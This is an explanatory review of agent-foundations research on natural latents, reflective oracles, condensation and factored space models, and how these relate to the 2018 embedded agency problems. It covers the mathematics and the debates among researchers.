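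A reviewer thought the result made natural latents more promising for agent theory, because it showed that they don't depend on Bayesian networks. But the post doesn't prove that any such latents exist. The reviewer suggested running a complicated program on long random strings, which should make the program a natural latent of its outputs. That would be an example, but not evidence that real drinks are like this. The reviewer also thought that people's categories depend partly on which features they care about, which the post's mathematics leaves out.

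No computer could run either inductor, but Demski and Garrabrant wouldn't object to that alone. In MIRI's text, they support studying a model nobody could run when it explains something about models people can run. They object to AIXI because it defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its world, which leaves out the problem they want to understand.

The bar example has the same problem. The customer considers only worlds that a program could produce, but a program generally can't produce a world with a bartender who acts on uncomputable predictions. The customer's hypotheses may therefore not include the actual bar. The post avoids this problem by giving both inductors the same list of separate drinks, which it calls its "most egregious simplification", and considering only how they sort the list.

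It also assumes that both use the same machine to run their programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls dependence on the machine a well-known problem with this kind of prediction. One response is that versions using different machines converge as they get more data, but this helps little when two strangers have exchanged only a couple of gestures. The post instead adds the overhead of simulating one machine on the other to the errors, which works if the machines are similar.

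The result assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help explain how an agent can model a world that is too big for it. That simplification may be harmless if the question is whether two minds can share a category without a long list of examples.

### Did the work return to self-referential maps?

The natural latent theorems don't cover cases like the traffic map, because they assume that the probabilities of the observables don't depend on what anyone predicts. Wentworth promised in 2019 to return to self-reference, but he hadn't done so by the time of his 2025 plan.

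His idea of a lazy world-model suggests a possible starting point. A program can contain a copy of its own source code, so a compact model could include itself and compute only the parts needed to answer a question. Someone would still have to show which questions such a model can answer and that its calculations finish.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Other researchers have continued to work on self-reference, mostly by building on AIXI. Their main problem is realizability in games, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player's list of hypotheses must include the other players' real strategies. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding a missing strategy to one player's list doesn't solve this. The addition may change that player's best strategy to one missing from the opponent's list, and adding that one can change the opponent's best strategy in turn.

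Kalai and Lehrer found a small list of strategies that works for a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and each would do better in any single round by defecting. A player following a strategy on the list cooperates either forever or up to a set round, and then always defects. If either player defects earlier, the player switches to permanent defection. If a player expects the opponent to defect from round 10, the best reply may be to defect from round 9, which is also on the list. But the list is useless against an opponent whose strategy isn't on it.

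In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found a class of strategies with a grain of truth that includes every computable strategy. They used reflective oracles, which their inventors had applied only to single-round games in 2015. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had published a first solution in 2016, but Leike and Taylor also co-wrote the 2025 paper, where they and their colleagues concluded that the earlier solution didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the grain-of-truth problem.

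A player can ask the oracle whether a given machine will produce a given output with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. A player can find the probability to within a thousandth in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range.

Now suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself is more likely than not to output heads, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, which makes the machine output heads half the time.

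Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies machines can compute with this oracle include best strategies for players whose beliefs cover all of those strategies. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because Bayesian theory doesn't require anyone to randomise.

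A second theorem covers players who don't know the rules, or even that there are other players. They use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to the best reply approaches 1 over time.

The strategies are *limit-computable*, which is weaker than computable. A computer can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, to find out whether a program ever stops, a computer can guess "no" and change to "yes" if the program stops. The guess will eventually be right, but while the program is still running, nobody can be sure that "no" is correct. This improves on the original oracles, which seemed much further from anything a computer could approximate,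 but it doesn't produce a small agent.

Earlier work had suggested that such convergence was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if every payoff changes by a small random amount, players in games like matching pennies almost never learn to predict one another. A rational player randomises only when two actions are equally good, and random changes to the payoffs make exact ties extremely unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their setting doesn't allow arbitrary changes to payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. It seems doubtful that ordinary agents could rely on either condition.

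All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of one culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption makes more sense for an agent that predicts itself. They show that their class includes agents that choose each action by predicting their own later behaviour instead of planning it. Earlier work on such agents assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered, but did not construct a class where this is true.

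### Agents that predict themselves and one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, goes further with self-modelling and cites the 2018 problem directly. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its environment. An agent therefore predicts its own actions and observations, and can treat its actions as evidence about other agents.

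Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the copy's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting gains a point whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability s, it expects 3s points from cooperating and 4 − 3s from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is more than two-thirds.

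Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of agents converge on an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. The researchers also prove that a predictor exists that can consistently consider universes where other agents use the same predictor. This predictor is an alternative to reflective oracles and makes the convergence result possible for a class that includes every computable universe.

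The third result is about similarity. A prior that favours short programs also favours universes in which the agent and its environment have parts in common. If K(π) is the length of the shortest description of the agent's strategy, K(ν) that of its environment and K(λ) that of the universe containing both, the degree of similarity is roughly

K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ),

plus a constant. Suppose an agent and an environment consisting mainly of its twin each take 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with both might take only 1,050, because the description needs to include the shared program only once. Ignoring the constant, the prior makes this pair 2⁹⁵⁰ times as likely as it would if it treated the agent and environment as unrelated.

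This bears on both realizability and naturalized induction, since the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. But a universe here is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and observations, and the agent starts with a fixed list of possible actions and observations. It never has to work out which particles make up its camera or memory, so the mismatch between mental and physical descriptions remains. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out cases where an agent rewrites its own strategy or the environment changes it, and they don't propose a way to assign probabilities to the number of copies of an agent.

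Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agents aren't small either, since they consider every computable universe. The researchers suggest a neural network trained on data from interacting agents as a practical counterpart. The network can predict an agent that is predicting it without simulating the endless chain of predictions, because it has learned from examples of agents predicting each other. A small agent might handle self-reference this way in practice, but the convergence proofs don't apply to a network too small to include the true universe among its hypotheses.

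## Did other embedded agency researchers turn to abstraction?

By the end of 2025, Garrabrant and Demski, who wrote the 2018 list, had both worked on abstraction, as Wentworth had. Garrabrant had co-written a theory of cause and effect that covers several levels of description at once. Demski was promoting a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, one of Garrabrant's co-authors. But neither Garrabrant nor Demski presented these theories as answers to the 2018 problems, and other researchers kept working on those problems directly.

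### Condensation

Eisenstat's "Condensation: a theory of concepts" (2025) is about organising information so that it is easy to use. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the idea by contrasting it with compression, which means recording everything in as little space as possible. A birdwatcher can shorten her diary by leaving out the species whenever the visitor is a starling, the most common bird at her feeder. But if she compresses the whole diary as tightly as possible, she may have to unpack all of it to look up a single visit.

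Eisenstat starts from a set of *given variables*. They needn't be observations, and Demski prefers to think of them as questions that someone wants answered. He compares the task to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks, which stand for the latent variables. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag.

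The notebooks tagged with a question must together contain the full answer. *Elementary condensation* (2026) illustrates this rule with the words of a short text. A single notebook that contains only "topic = animals" breaks the rule because it doesn't show whether a word was "cat" or "dog".

The score for a set of questions is the amount of information in the notebooks the clerk has to fetch, so lower is better. The score can't be lower than the amount of information in the answers. Eisenstat calls a condensation *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

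For example, suppose there are three cards, all the same colour, either red or blue. Cards 1 and 2 also show the same shape, either a circle or a square, while card 3 has no shape. Each card also has a letter from A to D, chosen separately. If every choice is random, the colour and the shape each carry one bit of information and each letter carries two, for a total of 8 bits. The table compares three ways to organise this information.

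| Cards asked about | Bits in the answer | One big notebook | One notebook per card | Separate notebooks for colour, shape and each letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Using the big notebook wastes effort on small questions, and separate notebooks for each card repeat whatever the cards share. Only the last system is perfect. It has one notebook for the colour, tagged with all three cards, one for the shape, tagged with cards 1 and 2, and one for each letter.

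A notebook can also rely on others that the clerk is sure to have fetched. Suppose red cards have circles 90% of the time and blue cards have squares 90% of the time. The clerk never fetches the shape notebook without the colour notebook, so the shape notebook needs to add only 0.47 bits instead of 1. Eisenstat's *conditioned score* takes this into account. If Λ_A is the latent tagged with the set A, the score for a set of questions Q is

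Σ H(Λ_A | all latents whose tags include A and more),

where the sum covers every A that has a question in common with Q.

### Do people who condense well agree?

Eisenstat proved a theorem about agreement. In Demski's summary, people who condense the same data well will understand it similarly and be able to translate between their understandings. The exact result is a little weaker. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that it applies to each latent grouped with all the latents above it, meaning those that have all of its tags and others besides. If two condensations are perfect, each such group in one determines the corresponding group in the other.

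The cards show why the bundles matter. Alice's second notebook records whether the shape is a circle. Bob's records whether the card is one of the "matching" kinds, a red circle or a blue square. If colour and shape are independent, Bob's system scores as well as Alice's, but you can't learn anything about the shape from his second notebook alone. You can work out the shape exactly if you also have the colour notebook. Alice and Bob therefore agree about colour, and about colour and shape together, but they don't share a separate concept of shape.

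Perfect condensation is also rare, because each latent has to be readable from any one of the given variables it contributes to, as the colour can be read from any card. Demski notes that some data can't be condensed even approximately.

Gillen and Chiang show that good prediction isn't enough either. They consider 36 points in four clusters, which belong to two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on a question about all 36, but badly on questions about most smaller sets. A model with latents for the centres of the clusters and groups does much better on those. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because a system trained only to predict may be accurate without organising what it knows around such latents.

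Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes the requirement so that determining a latent may take many given variables instead of one. In his example, each observation is the sum of rolls of a few biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum gives little information about a die's bias, but enough sums determine it closely. He calls the example artificial and would like better ones.

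Ordinary scenes are harder. Suppose the given variables are the colours at many points in a picture of a tree. One latent might describe the tree's position and rough shape, and smaller ones its branches. The tree latent shouldn't include information about a branch, but someone who hasn't seen that branch's part of the picture may not know the tree's rough shape. Eisenstat's definition works if trees are much bigger than branches, but he suspects that it fails for many visual scenes. This is a serious gap, since trees have been a standard example of a natural abstraction since 2019.

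He also expects that in some cases concepts won't match one to one. For example, two people can summarise a random walk by its position at a few times, but choose different times. Neither person's variables have exact counterparts among the other's, but each variable can be estimated well from a few of the other person's. Eisenstat hopes to prove that looser relations like this still give some information about how different minds can understand the same data.

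### How it compares with natural latents

Demski thinks that condensation and natural latents have similar goals and methods, since both are meant to explain what makes a latent variable a good one. Condensation allows for more structure. In the card example, no exact natural latent covers all three cards. Wentworth and Lorell require such a latent to be visible on every card and to account for everything the cards share. Only the colour is visible on all three, and it doesn't explain why cards 1 and 2 have the same shape. Condensation instead uses one latent for each group of cards that shares something. It also has latents for whatever is left over, such as the letters, which natural latents exclude.

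Gillen and Chiang worked out the connection in detail. Any approximate natural latent can serve as the shared part of an approximate condensation, with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation provides a natural latent for a group of variables if almost everything the variables share is in latents that contribute to the whole group. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

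Eisenstat differs from Wentworth more in philosophy than in mathematics. According to Demski, he finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents can have in common without assuming this. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's current theory also gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents. The questions still have to be chosen first, much as they did when Wentworth defined maps by the queries they can answer.

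Condensation addresses only part of the problem of how a small agent should think. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls its main advantage "local relevance", meaning that one can answer typical questions by looking at a small part of what one knows. A small agent needs this, and Wentworth's "lazy" world-model had a similar purpose. But condensation treats storage as unlimited, whereas Demski and Garrabrant's agent cannot fit its model inside its head. It also ignores the computation needed to answer a question once the clerk has the notebooks, which Demski acknowledges is a weakness.

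He suggests a version that counts both storage and retrieval. The best system would compress everything together if only storage mattered, and would compress each answer separately if only retrieval mattered and the clerk could choose exactly which notebooks to fetch. He thinks an interesting theory of abstraction might lie between the two. Such a theory would describe an embedded agent's position much better than the current one does, but he only sketches it.

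Demski traces his interest to his older idea that there should be a theory of "universal data-structures", which would derive the right way to organise data from a description of how people will use it. Condensation is the first work he has seen that feels to him like progress towards such a theory. He also sees possible uses in interpretability. Researchers could treat the activity inside a neural network as the given variables and condense it into more readable features, or they could build new kinds of network that resemble a good condensation. His post doesn't mention embedded agency or return to his 2019 objection that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is.

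### Factored space models

Garrabrant came to abstraction through causality. In 2021 he published a theory of *finite factored sets*, partly about inferring from data which variables come before others. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recast it as an alternative to causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Causal graphs work poorly when one variable is an exact function of others, as a gas's temperature is of its particles' energies. High-level descriptions are normally related to detailed ones in this way.

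Suppose a house has two rooms, and a faulty meter displays their average temperature plus a random error. Someone who knows the average can't learn more about the rooms' temperatures from the meter. Someone who knows both temperatures can't learn more about the average from it, because they can already calculate the average.

A graph with arrows from the rooms to the average and from the average to the meter captures only the first fact. If the arrow to the meter starts from the rooms instead, the graph captures only the second. No causal graph can capture both, because in any such graph the two facts together would imply that the meter has nothing to do with the temperatures.

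Garrabrant and colleagues start instead with independent sources of randomness, called *factors*. In this example, the factors are room 1, room 2 and the meter's error. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors needed to determine it, so the history of the average is {room 1, room 2} and the history of the meter reading includes all three factors. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factors.

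Learning something can change a variable's history. Once someone knows that the average is 20 degrees, the meter reading depends only on the error. Each room's temperature now depends on the factors for both rooms, because the known average ties them together. These histories don't overlap, so the room temperatures and the meter reading are independent given the average. If both room temperatures are known, nothing about the average remains uncertain, so its history is empty. The average is then independent of the meter reading, and the same model captures both this fact and the earlier one.

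Structural independence is stricter than ordinary statistical independence. For example, if someone flips two fair coins, knowing how the first landed doesn't help predict whether the two match. But this holds only if the second coin is exactly fair. If it lands heads 51% of the time, knowing the first result helps slightly. The first result and whether the coins match are therefore not structurally independent, as both depend on how the first coin landed.

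The paper's main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given it under every choice of probabilities for the factors. The variables can be at any level of detail.

This bears directly on the 2018 problem of multi-level models. Beckers and Halpern kept a separate causal model for each level and defined translations between them. Garrabrant and colleagues can put particles and temperature in the same model and ask whether one affects the other. But their high-level variables are exact functions of the detailed ones, so two levels can never contradict each other. This leaves open Demski and Garrabrant's question of what an agent should do when levels conflict.

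The theory doesn't distinguish good abstractions from bad ones either. Any function of the factors counts as a variable, even the temperature of one room multiplied by the day's meter error. Wentworth and Eisenstat, by contrast, try to explain why minds would use some variables and not others.

The factored space models paper presents a theory of causality as a key to understanding intelligent behaviour and mentions interpretability as a possible use, but it doesn't list embedded agency as a purpose. Its closest link to the 2018 list is a brief, undeveloped speculation about systems that refer to themselves. When a language model thinks about its own thinking, high-level summaries of its thoughts may affect the thoughts themselves, so the levels may not separate cleanly. Magdalena Wache wrote most of the text, so the stated purposes may not reflect Garrabrant's own reasons for starting the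 work.

Eisenstat also developed some of the early ideas behind factored space models, so condensation and factored space models count as two theories from one small group rather than independent discoveries that abstraction matters.

### World-models without an agent

In "World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need" (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that learning to read an AI's world-model might be enough for alignment, even if the AI's goals and habits of thought remained unclear. He expected the world-model to contain concepts people recognise, based on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2025 he proposed building stand-alone world-models that people could read and use without building an agent around them.

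Using a stand-alone model changes the 2018 problem more than Eisenstat's or Garrabrant's work does. Demski and Garrabrant asked how an agent could model a world that includes the agent. A stand-alone model has no agent to include, which removes much of the problem of naturalized induction. The model is still smaller than the world, so it has to leave things out. It can also still face self-reference, because if people act on its forecasts, the forecasts can change what it is trying to predict, as with the traffic map.

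### Where surveys put the agenda

Surveys of AI safety research mostly separate natural abstractions from the study of agents. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) places Wentworth's agenda under "Ontology identification", beside Christiano's work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. It puts research on what an agent is under a separate heading, "Understanding agency". According to the survey, Wentworth aims to check whether many systems learn similar abstractions. If they do, researchers can worry less about whether an AI will know what people mean by "love".

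The division had become less clear by 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has separate entries for agent foundations and natural abstractions, but its description of agent foundations also includes "abstractions" and "concepts". It lists Eisenstat under both. The survey's website, Shallow Review, lists condensation and factored space models among the results of natural abstractions research, and gives an estimate of one to ten people working on it full-time.

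*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts embedded agency under agent foundations, along with decision theory and bounded rationality, and doesn't include abstraction among its examples.

These classifications are weak evidence about researchers' motives. Arb Research says its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. But the classifications show how outsiders see the work, and outsiders can now describe natural abstractions without mentioning that the idea began as a theory for embedded agents.

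### Who kept to the older problems?

Arb Research names Demski as the researcher on tiling agents, which concerns how an AI can change itself without losing its goals. That problem falls under robust delegation on the 2018 list. The survey also includes, under agent foundations, a paper by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on how AIXI fails when it is embedded in its environment, and their work on games and reflective oracles.

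Kosoy also kept her focus on the agent. The 2023 survey summarises her programme as an attempt to define a more realistic agent, work out what it would mean for that agent to be aligned with people, and translate between its ontology and theirs. She therefore also needs a theory of translation, but as part of a theory of agents.

People who didn't turn to abstraction are easier to find than people who argued against it. One reader of Demski's post objected that physics and communications engineering, which supply many of the ideas behind these theories, may have little to do with agents or values. The reader argued that almost everything of value will eventually be abstract computation, which need not be organised like the physical world. Another reader replied that the same problems would probably come up inside the computations. If the first reader is right, studying gases and trees would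 teach us a lot about our current surroundings but less about agency.

Yudkowsky has doubts about whether AI systems will share human concepts, though in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expected some noticeable agreement between an AI's ontology and ours on "the purely predictive aspects of the natural world". That covers trees and perhaps electrons, but not an AI's picture of its own workings. An embedded agent also needs such a picture, and there is little reason to expect it to resemble a human's.
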